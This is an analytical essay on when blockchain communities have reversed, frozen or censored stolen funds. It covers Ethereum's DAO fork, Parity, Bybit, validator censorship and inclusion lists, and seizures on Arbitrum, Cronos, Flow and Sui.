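In February 2025 thieves took more than 401,000 ether from Bybit, according to DL News' *Bybit’s $1.5bn loss rekindles Ethereum blockchain rollback chatter, critics say unlikely*. The $1.5 billion loss probably includes other tokens, since it would otherwise value each ether at about $3,700, well above its price at the time. The thieves had compromised the machines of the people who signed for Bybit's wallet, according to Blockworks. The transfer therefore had valid signatures, and every node accepted it.

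There was a strong moral case for taking the ether back. Investigators blamed North Korea for the theft. A White House official cited by CriptoNoticias said that up to half of the country's foreign currency in 2023 came from cyberattacks and stolen cryptocurrency, which it would use to pay for missiles and nuclear weapons. Arthur Hayes, the former head of the exchange BitMEX, said he would support another intervention because the community had already voted against immutability in 2016. Sherwood News reported that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, suggested leaving the decision to a community vote.

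The Ethereum developer Tim Beiko called a rollback of the Bybit theft "technically intractable", and he was right that the 2016 fork was a poor model. Bybit's thieves faced no waiting period and soon began to spread the ether over many accounts. Even if developers had written and tested new software in a week, they would have had to publish a list of accounts to empty, and the thieves could then have moved the ether to new accounts within minutes. A rule that followed the ether from account to account would have taken it from anyone who had since bought it honestly.

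A rollback cancels everyone's payments, so nobody has to list which ones to reverse, but the damage to bystanders grows with every hour of delay. Cronos rolled back less than two hours of transactions in 2026. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that nothing in the mathematics of Bitcoin or Ethereum prevents a rollback, but that thousands of independent miners or validators could hardly coordinate one.

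Many people would have refused anyway. Blockworks' opinion piece argues that a centralised exchange was at fault, and that practically nobody could force a rollback unless the whole network's survival was at risk. This exception matters because the size of The DAO theft persuaded some people in 2016 that Ethereum itself was in danger.

### Which circumstances were necessary

| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity, 2017–18 | Bybit, 2025 |
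|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the money could move | At least 41 days | Unlimited | None |
| Location | 116 listed accounts | 587 wallets, one deleted library | One wallet, then many accounts |
| Share of all ether | About 15% | Under 0.7% | About 0.5% at most |
| Agreed theft, known victims | Yes, with some dissent | Known victims, but nobody had the money | Yes |
| Small community with trusted leaders | Yes | Larger, and openly divided | Much larger |
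| Other contracts entangled | Few | Few | Many |
| Harm to bystanders from a rescue | Slight and temporary | None directly | Large |

The percentages for Parity and Bybit are upper limits, because they assume that no more than the 80 million ether of 2016 existed.

Parity's case shows that time, known addresses and a lack of bystanders are not enough for a fork. They still look necessary for a rescue like the one in 2016. An edit to the ledger misses the money if the software cannot identify the accounts that hold it when the edit runs, and if the thief has already sold the ether, somebody innocent bears the loss. The refusal to help Bybit adds little evidence, since people also had other reasons to refuse. The time to act need not come from a delay in the contract, because the network can also act while a thief leaves stolen ether at one address, even years later.

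A fork also needs support, and Parity didn't have enough. The share of ether at stake probably best explains why. In 2016, even ether holders with no DAO tokens had reason to fear a thief with 5% of the currency. In 2018, holders without a Parity wallet lost nothing if the ether stayed locked, and might even have gained a little because locking it made the remaining ether scarcer.

Other differences may also have mattered. By 2018 people had seen one fork split the network, and many blamed Parity for releasing careless code. Three cases are too few to separate these causes.

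The refusal counts against Gerard's rule that code is law until very large holders are in danger of losing money. Parity was well connected and its customers included a very large holder, but they couldn't get the change they wanted. A weaker version of Gerard's suspicion could still be true, that influential losers are more likely to get a hearing. Schoedon's proposal got one quickly, and a participant in the discussion complained that editors had approved it as a draft within 40 minutes.

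### Why a fork would be harder now

Since 2016, people have built Ethereum contracts for lending, trading and saving, known collectively as decentralised finance or DeFi. These contracts pool many people's money, which makes it difficult to take back one person's.

Suppose ether costs $2,500 and a thief deposits 60 stolen ether in a lending contract as security for a loan of $100,000 in stablecoins. The thief then sends the stablecoins to another network and never repays. If an edit returned the 60 ether to the victim, nothing would secure the loan, and the people who lent the stablecoins would lose $100,000. If the edit left the lending contract alone, the victim would get nothing back.

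A rollback causes a similar problem for bridges, which move value between blockchains. A typical bridge locks ether on Ethereum and issues an equal number of tokens on another network. If Carol locks 10 ether and Ethereum's validators then roll the ledger back to before her deposit, she gets her ether back but also keeps the 10 tokens, because the other network has its own record. The bridge is then 10 ether short of what it needs to back its tokens. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told Sherwood News that reversing Bybit's transactions would disrupt DeFi, bridges and apps.

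A fork that splits the network causes further trouble because it copies every contract. In a passage that DSHR's Blog quotes, the writer Jon Reiter imagines a trading pool that contains WBTC, a token backed by bitcoin in a company's custody, and Circle's USDC. After the fork, there are two copies of the pool. If Circle honours USDC on one ledger and the custodian honours WBTC on the other, each pool contains one real asset and one worthless one. Traders would rush to swap the worthless tokens for the real ones.

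Some contracts depend on promises from several issuers. Reiter's example is DAI, a stablecoin backed by a mixture of other tokens, which would keep working on a ledger only if the issuers of all those tokens chose that ledger. Blockworks' *Stablecoins Will Only Have Value on PoS Ethereum Post-Merge* reports that Marc Zeller, who worked on the large lending market Aave, expected it to have a $1.4 billion shortfall on a ledger that the issuers had rejected.

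Qureshi and Lee, in *Ethereum is now unforkable, thanks to DeFi*, conclude that Ethereum will never again have "a meaningful minority fork", arguing that dissenters could not keep a second ledger in working order. This argument is narrower than the title suggests, because it does not rule out a large majority changing a balance.

A partial test came in 2022, when some miners planned a rival proof-of-work ledger. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether declared beforehand that they would support the proof-of-stake version. Fortune (2022) called their support critical because most DeFi applications depended on stablecoins. Buterin had also said that Circle's choice could become an important factor in a contentious fork, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin*. DSHR's Blog reported that the miners' version, EthereumPOW, started with about 8% of Ethereum's former mining power and soon fell to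 about 3%.

This supports Qureshi and Lee's claim if "meaningful" excludes a ledger as small as EthereumPOW. It is weaker evidence that the issuers decided the outcome, since most users and developers already wanted proof of stake and the issuers may have followed them. The issuers would have more influence over a rescue that divided users evenly.

Entanglement therefore makes a divided fork much more damaging, so users would want to be surer of general agreement before starting one. But if the stablecoin issuers and most users did agree on a rescue, the dissenters' ledger would probably be worth less than Ethereum Classic was in 2016, and the thief would keep less. Entanglement protects only money that has been mixed with other people's, so it does little for ether that has stayed in one contract, such as the ether in Parity's wallets.

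### Buterin's argument against asking, and the replies

Even if users could agree on a rescue, they might have good reason to refuse it. Buterin gave one in a 2023 post against relying on social consensus. Bitcompare quotes his general concern about adding functions to a blockchain's core, that "each such extension makes the core itself more fragile".

His concern applies even to a project whose users deserve help. A bug could cause a $5 billion loss on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. If the network's users expected a fork, they would campaign for one, and everyone who runs Ethereum's software would have to take a side. A split would then harm people who had never used the network. Expecting a fork also gives developers less reason to be careful. An opponent of EIP-999 wrote that a bailout would lead developers to think they could ignore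 good practice.

Buterin supported the 2016 fork, but on the day of the theft he was already trying to limit the need for another one. In his notice, he advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in a contract. He made an exception for tokens whose value depends on an agreement outside Ethereum, because their users can agree to replace them without changing anyone's ether.

One reply to this position, which Hayes made in his remark about Bybit, is that a community that has made an exception cannot claim immutability as a principle. That is a fair criticism of anyone who says Ethereum's ledger can never change. But Buterin's argument is about what people should expect in future, and the refusal to help Parity had already given them reason to expect less help.

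Dan Phifer, whose company Musiconomi lost access to funds in a Parity wallet, told Bitcoin Magazine that people should ask what a blockchain is for. He argued that if it is meant to give individuals control of their own assets, leaving them permanently locked out may go against that purpose more than editing the blockchain would.

A more recent proposal to free Parity's ether is meant to address Buterin's concern. *EIP-XXXX*, a draft still without a number, would set a general rule instead of asking for a favour. The rule would restore a shared library if an outsider had destroyed it through a flaw in its access controls and the contracts that relied on it had permanently stopped working. Its main test of consent requires the owners of at least half of the affected ether to agree and fewer than 10% to object. The community would vote once on the rule, and the software would then apply it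 without a separate vote for each victim. The proposal's supporters trace this approach to EIP-156, which Buterin proposed in 2016.

They also want a decision soon, because a planned upgrade could lead to the removal of long-unused accounts from Ethereum's active records. A general rule reduces the scope for favouritism, but Parity's library is the only case the proposal discusses. Users would still have to accept a hard fork to adopt the rule. One person who replied predicted that developers would ignore the proposal because of the precedent it would set. That precedent would be narrow, since the rule excludes thefts that work by calling a contract again before it has updated its records, and so would have left The DAO's ether with the 2016 attacker.

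## Whether validators can block funds without a fork

Since 2016, Ethereum's users have refused every request for a fork to recover money. Blocking a thief's payments might take far fewer people, because validators could do it without anyone else installing new software.

Axios' *How transactions might be censored after Ethereum changes next month* (2022) explained that validators could block a payment in two ways under proof of stake. In weak censorship, a validator whose turn it is to propose a block leaves the payment out, which works only until a willing validator gets a turn. In strong censorship, validators also refuse to vote for, or build on, anyone else's block that contains the payment. If a majority takes part, the network drops that block and the payment with it.

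Allen and colleagues write that blockchains "in principle" remain available to their users even when an adversary controls some of the validators. In practice, this depends on how many validators the adversary controls and which kind of censorship they practise.

### How long weak censorship delays a payment

Suppose a share *c* of validators leave Thief's payment out of their blocks. Proposers are chosen at random, so the next block excludes the payment with probability *c*, and *n* blocks in a row exclude it with probability *c*ⁿ.

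Thief must wait for at least one block. With probability *c*, that block excludes the payment, and Thief still has the same average wait, E, ahead. So E = 1 + *c*E, which gives E = 1/(1 − *c*) blocks of 12 seconds each.

| Share of validators leaving the payment out | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after 10 blocks (2 minutes) | Time until the payment is 99% likely to be in |
|---|---|---|---|
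| 50% | 2 blocks, or 24 seconds | 0.1% | 84 seconds |
| 90% | 10 blocks, or 2 minutes | 35% | About 9 minutes |
| 99% | 100 blocks, or 20 minutes | 90% | About 92 minutes |

Consistent with the formula, Buterin said in August 2022 that if 80% of validators ran censoring software, a payment would still be included after five blocks on average, or about a minute (Blockworks, *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*).

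Weak censorship is a very poor way to freeze money. For a 50% chance of keeping one payment out for a day (7,200 blocks), the censors would need about 99.99% of validators.

A short delay can still do damage. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) gives the example of an auction, where a bid that arrives one block late is worthless. It also describes a contract in which people must send a sealed message and open it before a deadline, much like the bounty for vandalising the Washington Monument. If censors delay the opening past the deadline, the contract treats the sender as having failed to open it. A two-minute delay might also give a stablecoin issuer enough time to freeze an agent's coins before the agent can swap them for ether.

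The formula assumes that each block is drawn independently, which is true of validators but less so of the companies that now assemble most blocks. Nearly all validators get ready-made blocks from specialised builders, who earn extra money by choosing and ordering the transactions. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite evidence that two builders assembled more than 80% of all blocks in 2024 and 2025. If one builder wins many blocks in a row, a long run of exclusions is more likely than *c*ⁿ.

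### How many validators strong censorship takes

Suppose a willing validator publishes block 4 with Thief's payment in it. The censoring validators ignore block 4 and vote for block 3, and the next censor to propose a block builds on block 3. Nodes follow the branch with more votes, so block 4 drops out of the ledger and its proposer loses the fees.

In Ethereum's proof of stake, the censors' power depends on three thresholds:

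- **More than one-third of the stake.** The censors can keep a block with Thief's payment from becoming final, but they cannot remove it. If the deadlock lasts more than a few epochs, the protocol also begins to shrink the stake of validators who are not voting on the main branch, until the others have the two-thirds that finality requires.
- **More than half.** The censors can outvote everyone else on which block comes next and so keep the payment out for good. Spiesberger and Hartenstein put the committee that votes in each slot at about 30,000 validators in 2025. In a random sample that large, a group with 52% of all validators would have a majority practically every time.
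- **Two-thirds.** The censors can make their own branch final without anyone else's votes, after which ordinary node software will not go back to the other branch.

The Block points out that if a majority refused to vote for such blocks, that would amount to a soft fork. So, strictly speaking, only weak censorship is possible without a fork. But users could not reject this soft fork just by keeping their old software, because it would accept the censors' blocks. They would have to organise their own fork, for instance one that removed the censors' stake.

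Financial incentives make strong censorship hard to start and hard for a validator to leave. While most validators accept Thief's payments, a validator who votes against blocks containing them gives up part of its reward. Once most validators reject those blocks, anyone who includes a payment from Thief loses the whole block. Even a validator who disapproves of censorship then has a reason to go along, as the reluctant mining pool did in July 2016.

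Validators on some smaller networks have frozen addresses. Ethereum's block producers came closest in June 2016, when they were still miners.

### The soft fork that miners abandoned

A week after the theft from The DAO, *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced a version of the node program Geth that let miners vote on a freeze. They would vote using the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block and which miners could already raise or lower slightly with every block. Supporters of the freeze would lower it from 4.7 million units of gas towards 3.14 million. If the limit was at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, about six days after the announcement, the freeze would begin.

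Miners with the new version would then refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or a child DAO, and any block that contained one. A few approved accounts could still withdraw ether to return it to its owners. The plan was thus strong censorship, and miners voted on whether to adopt it. Those who had voted against the freeze would still enforce it if they had updated, and those who had not updated risked losing their blocks.

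It would also have trapped the ether of members who had left The DAO honestly, and Szilágyi proposed releasing that ether in a later update. Hacking, Distributed calculated that if the plan had worked, the thief's share would have stayed frozen and investors would have recovered 0.70 ether for each ether invested.

On 28 June, two days before the freeze was due, the same blog described a way to cripple the network almost for free. A miner often has to run a transaction to learn which contracts it will touch, because the program may compute the address of the thief's contract as it runs, or call that contract only after a certain block number.

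Normally the sender pays for that computation even if the transaction fails, because the miner records the failure in the block and collects the fee. Miners enforcing the soft fork couldn't do this for a transaction that called the thief's contract. Under Ethereum's rules such a transaction could succeed, so nodes would reject a block that recorded it as a failure, and the other miners enforcing the soft fork would reject a block that recorded it as a success. The miner therefore had to discard the transaction and received no fee.

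An attacker could therefore write a transaction that used nearly all the computation a block allows and called the thief's contract only at the end. A very high fee would lead miners to choose it first. They would run the whole transaction and discard it when it reached that call, with more like it waiting. The attacker would pay nothing, and the miners enforcing the freeze would produce nearly empty blocks. Miners outside the soft fork could fill their blocks, but the majority would reject those blocks.

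None of the remedies was good. A lower gas cap would have reduced the waste but shut out complex contracts. Miners could have banned each account that sent such a transaction, forcing the attacker to keep opening new ones. Other nodes could have run transactions before passing them on, but a transaction that looked harmless in one block could call the thief's contract in the next. Lange rated both the likelihood and the severity of an attack as high. He also noted that the freeze was not urgent, since The DAO's waiting period still locked the ether. Miners reversed their votes, and the developers withdrew the release.

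A week later, Hacking, Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued from the flaw that even a majority of miners could not exclude transactions based on what the transactions did when run, since anyone could punish the attempt. It made an exception for features that are easy to check beforehand, such as the sender's address.

That exception covers a great deal of money. Miners or validators can see who signed a payment without running any contract code, so they can reject payments from an ordinary account with almost no computation. The 2016 flaw protects contracts that accept calls from any account, such as one that pays an AI agent 10 ether a month no matter who requests the payment, but it doesn't protect the agent's own account.

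The conclusion was too strong even for contracts. From 2022, many builders and relays filtered out transactions with particular contracts, and the network kept working. Builders already run many candidate transactions before choosing among them, so a wasted run is probably less of a problem for them than it was for a miner in 2016. The danger remains, however. *Unaligned Incentives (2025)* cites research by Yaish and colleagues on sequences of transactions that look profitable to builders but turn out to be invalid, wasting the builders' work. The flaw makes censorship by contract harder, and it made the rushed version in 2016 unworkable.

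### What the filters did to Tornado Cash

The US sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022 led to weak censorship on a large scale. Ethereum switched to proof of stake the next month, and validators began getting most of their blocks through relays, which pass blocks from builders to validators and hide the contents until the validator has signed. Several relays, including Flashbots, the largest at the time, filtered out transactions with the sanctioned addresses. A validator could obey the sanctions by connecting only to those relays.

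The share of filtered blocks varies with the date and the blocks counted. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation (2023)* found that filtering relays at first supplied more than 80% of blocks from builders. Some validators still built their own, so the share of all blocks was lower. That share passed 51% over a 24-hour period on 14 October 2022, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*. It later dropped, according to the title of The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (OFAC is the Treasury office that runs the sanctions).

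Filtering more than 51% of blocks did not stop Tornado Cash, because validators who bought filtered blocks still voted for other validators' unfiltered ones. With half of all blocks filtered, the formula gives an average wait of two blocks instead of one, or 12 extra seconds. The survey *SoK (2022)* measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones. This difference of about six seconds is smaller than the formula's 12, but a few very long waits raise an average much more than a median, so the two figures are broadly compatible.

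The filters also let some sanctioned transactions through. *SoK* found that three relays that claimed to comply with the sanctions still passed on blocks containing them. When the Treasury updated its list on 8 November 2022, none of the complying relays adapted promptly, and three weeks later Flashbots relayed a block with a transaction involving a newly listed address. An agent that kept opening new accounts might evade such a filter for some time.

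Nobody forced the remaining validators to accept Tornado Cash's transactions. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, examines why they did. It covers the ten largest proposers, which together accounted for more than half of all blocks. Some never accepted a block with a Tornado Cash transaction, while others accepted hundreds a month, and each was consistent over time. The two largest, with about 40% of blocks between them, accepted such blocks throughout.

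Validators could easily have obeyed the sanctions, since they can usually tell from the builder's name whether a block is filtered. Unfiltered blocks also paid them 15% to 23% less. The economists conclude that large validators accepted these blocks because they value resistance to censorship. The lower fees are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because a validator who always took the highest offer could have ended up with unfiltered blocks mainly in quiet periods, when every offer was low. The consistency of each proposer's choices is better evidence that proposers followed a policy rather than the price.

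The result depended on few people, whatever their reasons. From August 2023, one company, Titan Builder, supplied nearly all the unfiltered blocks that the two largest proposers accepted. The same concentration made strong censorship difficult. If two proposers with 40% of the stake refuse to censor, a majority requires more than five-sixths of the remaining stake. If those two had joined the censors, a majority would have needed only a little more support. Some large proposers may be pools of separately run machines, which would be harder to coordinate.

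### Fewer users, but no blocked contracts

The sanctions hurt Tornado Cash far more by deterring users than by delaying their payments. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools (2025)* tracked the mixer's deposits and withdrawals on three networks from January 2020 to June 2025. Activity fell sharply after the sanctions, the pools for large sums emptied first, and activity did not rebound when the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Losing users is especially harmful to a mixer because each payment is easier to trace when there are fewer of them.

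The New York Fed's full study, *Regulating decentralized systems (2024)*, also found a lasting fall in the number of transactions and the variety of users, but net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) recovered to their earlier level or higher in most pools. Both findings can be true if fewer people deposited but left more money in. The studies also cover different periods, and the Fed's data stop before the sanctions ended. People determined to ignore the law could still use the contracts, and they are the users that sanctions on a money-laundering tool most need to stop.

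In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for Tornado Cash users who had sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's immutable contracts were not property in this sense, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them, and that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list four months later.

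Defenders of unstoppable code can fairly count this as a success for immutability, because the court relied on the fact that nobody could change the contracts. But the ruling only removed a legal reason to censor, and validators can still do so. It interprets one statute, which Congress could amend. It also covers code that nobody controls, so it gives little protection to an agent that keeps its ether in an ordinary account. Somebody or something holds the key to that account, and ether is much easier to regard as property than a program with no owner.

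### Inclusion lists

Ethereum's developers plan to make weak censorship harder with inclusion lists, specified in *EIP-7805* (Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024). In every slot, the protocol would pick 16 validators at random, and each would publish a list of up to 8 kilobytes of payments it had seen waiting. Whoever produced the next block would have to include the payments on all 16 lists. The other validators would compare the block with the lists they had received and refuse to vote for it if a payment was missing, unless the sender could no longer pay or the block had no room left.

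Any one of the 16 list-makers can put a payment on a list. If a share *c* of validators censors, the probability that a payment stays out of a block is *c*¹⁷, because all 16 list-makers and the block's producer must leave it out. With 90% of validators censoring, the lists cut the average wait from 10 blocks to 1.2. With 99% censoring, they cut it from 100 blocks to a little over six. These figures assume that the producer and the voting validators obey the lists.

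EIP-7805 needs a hard fork, and Ethereum has not adopted it on the live network. In February, Peaster (2026) reported in *Ethereum Is Getting a Censorship Shield with EIP-7805* that developers had scheduled it for the Hegotá upgrade, which they then expected in the second half of 2026. But Ethereum's *focil-devnet-0 spec* gives a target date of 31 August 2026 for the first test network, so a launch before the end of 2026 looks optimistic.

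*Hegotá Headliner Proposal* argues that the lists would guarantee every valid payment a place in a block within a limited time and stop a few intermediaries from filtering payments as they please. The case for the lists doesn't depend on sanctions. In September 2025, months after the Treasury had dropped Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, Spiesberger and Hartenstein found that each block left out an average of 8.3 transactions whose fees should have got them in. Builders probably omitted many of these because a different selection earned more.

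Spiesberger and Hartenstein doubt that the lists would stop a censor willing to pay. List-makers would earn nothing for including a payment and lose nothing for omitting it, so a small bribe should persuade them to leave it out. They calculate that a censor could bribe all 16 list-makers for less than €2 per block, compared with about €0.10 per block to keep out a typical payment without lists. Censorship would still cost less than €14,400 a day, which is little to someone trying to delay a payment worth millions.

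One proposal would require each builder to publish every transaction it leaves out, and a committee would check that none are missing. The next builder would have to include those transactions or lose its entire reward. A builder could still delay a payment by one block, but keeping it out for longer would cost roughly ten times as much as under the other proposals.

Their estimate of €2 assumes that every validator accepts any bribe that leaves it better off. They defend this by noting that over 90% of validators adopted the software for buying blocks, despite warnings that it would encourage censorship. Thiery and colleagues instead assume that at least one list-maker in 16 will act honestly without being paid. The Tornado Cash record gives this second assumption some support, because proposers with a large share of the blocks stuck to a policy for years regardless of fees. If even a fifth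 of validators refused all bribes, a randomly drawn committee of 16 would have less than a 3% chance of including none of them.

DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade* also reports criticism that the lists create new risks for validators. One such risk could be legal. At present, a validator in a country with sanctions can use filtered blocks and leave forbidden payments for others to include. With inclusion lists, the same validator would have to include a forbidden payment if it were listed, or lose the block.

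Inclusion lists would not prevent strong censorship, because the validators who are supposed to enforce them would be the ones refusing to vote. The lists might even make strong censorship more likely. If a law forbade most validators to process an agent's payments, they could comply today by leaving the payments out of their own blocks, and the agent would wait a few more blocks. Under inclusion lists, they would have to break the law, stop validating or jointly reject every block that contained the payments.

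## Freezes, seizures and rollbacks on other networks

Ethereum's users have only once edited balances to recover stolen money. On other networks, people have taken or cancelled a holder's money without the holder's signature at least six times since 2020, sometimes within hours. They usually had far fewer people to persuade.

### Arbitrum's council of twelve

Arbitrum One is a layer-2 network built on Ethereum, where contracts define how it works. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token can upgrade those contracts by a vote that takes weeks. In an emergency, nine of the twelve members of the Arbitrum Security Council can upgrade them at once. The token holders elect the council's members.

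On Saturday 18 April 2026, thieves took about $293 million from Kelp, which issues rsETH, a token representing staked ether. According to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026), they attacked a bridge Kelp had built with LayerZero, a messaging system between blockchains, and LayerZero blamed North Korea. By Monday, 30,766 ether from the theft, worth about $71 million, was in an ordinary account on Arbitrum One.

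The council acted that night. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26pm Eastern on 21 April, but The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same hour on 20 April. The earlier date must be right, since council members were publicly discussing the freeze on the 21st.

Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum through a contract named the Inbox, which normally records who really sent each one. In a single Ethereum transaction, the council did three things:

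1. It replaced the Inbox's code with a version that let the council name any address as the sender.
2. It sent a message in the thief's name, ordering a transfer of the 30,766 ether to an address ending in "DA0".
3. It put the old code back.

Arbitrum's nodes carried out the order as if the thief had given it. Nobody had to install new software, because the nodes' existing rules required them to trust the Inbox. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), which an AI system wrote from forum posts, adds that the forged transactions have blank signature fields. They also use up the serial numbers that the account's next transactions would have used, so any payment the thief had signed in advance with one of those numbers is no longer valid.

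This was a seizure, as in 2016, because the ether left the thief's account, though Arbitrum called it a freeze. It required nine signatures rather than a network-wide change of software. The transfer didn't use the thief's key, so an AI agent that kept its only key in a sealed processor would have lost the ether in the same way.

The council found the decision harder than the procedure. Griff Green, a council member who was one of the white hats who rescued The DAO's ether in 2016, wrote of "countless hours of debates". Steven Goldfeder, whose company develops Arbitrum, said the council at first leaned towards doing nothing, according to Index.vn. The count of nine votes out of twelve, which Bitcoinist treats as a sign of division, is weak evidence of it, since nine is the minimum and the other three members may not have had to sign.

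Many people on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council, and several of them also asked what would stop it from doing this again in a less clear case. The council had consulted law enforcement about the thief's identity, but it had published no criteria for intervening. Robby Greenfield, in a reply to the Arbitrum Foundation's notice, called the scope of the council's power "effectively unlimited", because a council that can replace the core contracts can change anything that depends on them. Nine council members can therefore override even a contract on Arbitrum that was written to be immutable.

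The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* gives the opponents' main argument, that someone could force a council with this power to use it against anyone. Haseeb Qureshi, who had earlier argued with a co-author that DeFi made Ethereum "unforkable", defended the freeze. His defense is consistent with that earlier argument, which was about splitting a network, because the council's transaction left Arbitrum with one ledger.

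### What happened to Kelp's ether afterwards

A court soon became involved. On 25 April, Aave Labs and others proposed sending the ether to DeFi United, a fund for restoring the value of rsETH. The thieves had borrowed against stolen rsETH on Aave, a lending market. This left Aave with bad debts of $190 million or more, so its users had a large stake in the outcome.

On 1 May, lawyers served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO, the body of ARB holders who vote on the network's affairs. Their clients had won judgments of about $877 million, before interest, against North Korea in American courts. In the notice, reproduced in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP* (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and others, 2026), the lawyers claimed that North Korea had an interest in the ether and forbade the DAO to move it.

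In an emergency motion on 4 May, Aave LLC, an American company belonging to Aave Labs, argued that a thief does not become the owner of stolen property, so the ether still belonged to the victims. Four days later the court allowed token holders to vote on moving the ether to Aave LLC's wallet. The restraint would still apply there, so Aave LLC could not spend or transfer the ether until the court agreed. The order protected anyone who voted from a charge of violating the notice, but it did not decide who owned the ether.

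If the creditors had served such a notice before the council acted, it would have achieved nothing, because the thief held the ether and would have ignored it. Once the council had taken the ether, the creditors could serve the notice on somebody who would obey it. A participant in the thread raised this problem, objecting that Aave LLC would be "a much easier entity to control and sue" than the DAO.

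Returning the ether also took much longer than seizing it. A preliminary vote had approved the release, but Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* lists a three-day delay and a binding vote of 14 to 16 days among the remaining steps. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) reports that DeFi United had secured more than $300 million by 30 April, so Kelp's users did not have to depend entirely on the ether's release.

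### The second seizure took four hours

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance across ten networks. The first suspicious transfers began at about 20:05 UTC, and most of the money moved within 20 minutes, according to UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026). Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that Arbitrum's council acted at 00:08 UTC, about four hours after the first transfers, compared with more than two days in the Kelp case. The council used the same temporary change to the Inbox as in that case and took 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $31 million at the prices Basis Desk gave a few days later.

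The council probably acted faster because it had the method ready and had already debated whether to use it. Its speed in other emergencies suggests that agreement and urgency matter more than the technical means. In October 2025 it fixed a software bug about two hours after hearing of it, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026 it took nearly three days to deal with a flaw in Arbitrum's voting system, which the Arbitrum Foundation said had put no funds at risk.

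Arbitrum's share was half a percent of what the thieves took. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that they still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. Nobody on Ethereum or Bitcoin has powers like those of Arbitrum's council. Apart from companies that issue stablecoins, the council is the only one the article lists as having frozen assets after the theft. That makes one network in ten, although the list may leave out small sums, and some of the other networks may have had little to freeze besides stablecoins.

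Lawyers were involved from the start this time. Binance asked for the money back on 5 November and offered to cover, without limit, the legal costs of the council, the Arbitrum Foundation and Arbitrum's developers. Two weeks later it obtained a $6.5 billion freezing order in Abu Dhabi, along with orders against some companies and other parties that held frozen assets. Binance told Khaleej Times, in *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026), that some of these parties needed formal legal authority before they could return anything. According to Coin Insider, the court named the Arbitrum Foundation among them, and Binance's proposal forbids delivery while any court order prevents it. Voting was due to end on 4 December. If the proposal passes, the DAO will have to change the Inbox again to release the money.

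### Cronos and the limits of a rollback

In August 2026, Cronos validators discarded 10,961 blocks after an attack on the lending service Tectonic. This affected every account on the network, whereas Arbitrum's method affected only one.

The delay made it worse. The team spotted the attack about 36 minutes after it began, according to The Block, but the discarded history covers 1 hour 54 minutes. About two-thirds of the lost time therefore came after the team had noticed the attack, while honest users kept making payments that the validators would later cancel. A network that wants to be able to roll back would do well to halt before it debates whether to do so.

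The Cronos team defended the decision by saying that the alternative was to restart with the borrowed assets still under the attacker's control. Cronos could also have restarted with a rule against the attacker's addresses and then edited the balances, as Ethereum's users did. That would have spared bystanders but taken longer to write and check, because the attacker had borrowed from nine markets. Cronos was producing blocks again about 11 hours after the attack began. Cronos Network (2026) announced that node operators could restart with a new version of the software and a fresh copy of the ledger.

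The rollback could not reach the $9.19 million that had already been moved to other networks, and it may have passed part of that loss to people there. As in the earlier example of Carol's 10 ether, a rollback can leave a bridge without the coins that back its tokens. If a thief has sold those tokens to an honest buyer, the loss falls on that buyer or on the bridge. The victims get their money back partly at the expense of people on a network that had no say in the rollback.

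Exchanges face a similar risk. If a customer deposited coins during the discarded two hours, sold them and withdrew dollars, the rollback returns the coins to the customer but does not reverse the dollar withdrawal. A week after the attack, Cronos was still working with exchanges and bridges to make their records match. Companies that supply blockchain data also had to start again. Tatum describes replaying everything from the last surviving block.

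Objections from businesses such as the bridge company deBridge stopped a rollback on Flow, another independent blockchain, in December 2025. After a $3.9 million exploit, Flow planned to restore its state from before the attack. Catenaa's *Flow Faces Backlash Over Exploit Rollback* (2025) reports deBridge's complaints that nobody had warned it and that the plan could hurt innocent users while leaving the attacker unaffected. deBridge suggested a hard fork aimed only at the stolen assets, and LayerZero backed the idea. Flow dropped the rollback on 29 December. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that it decided to keep its transaction history, restrict the accounts involved and destroy the fraudulent tokens.

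The objectors were surely right, given how small the sum was. Cronos had about thirty times as much at stake, and most of it was still on the network when the validators stopped.

### Sui: validators who would not sign

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui network, and moved roughly $60 million of it to Ethereum within hours. Sui's validators then began to ignore all transactions from the attacker's addresses, which trapped the remaining $162 million or so. Ethereum's miners had planned and abandoned the same measure in June 2016.
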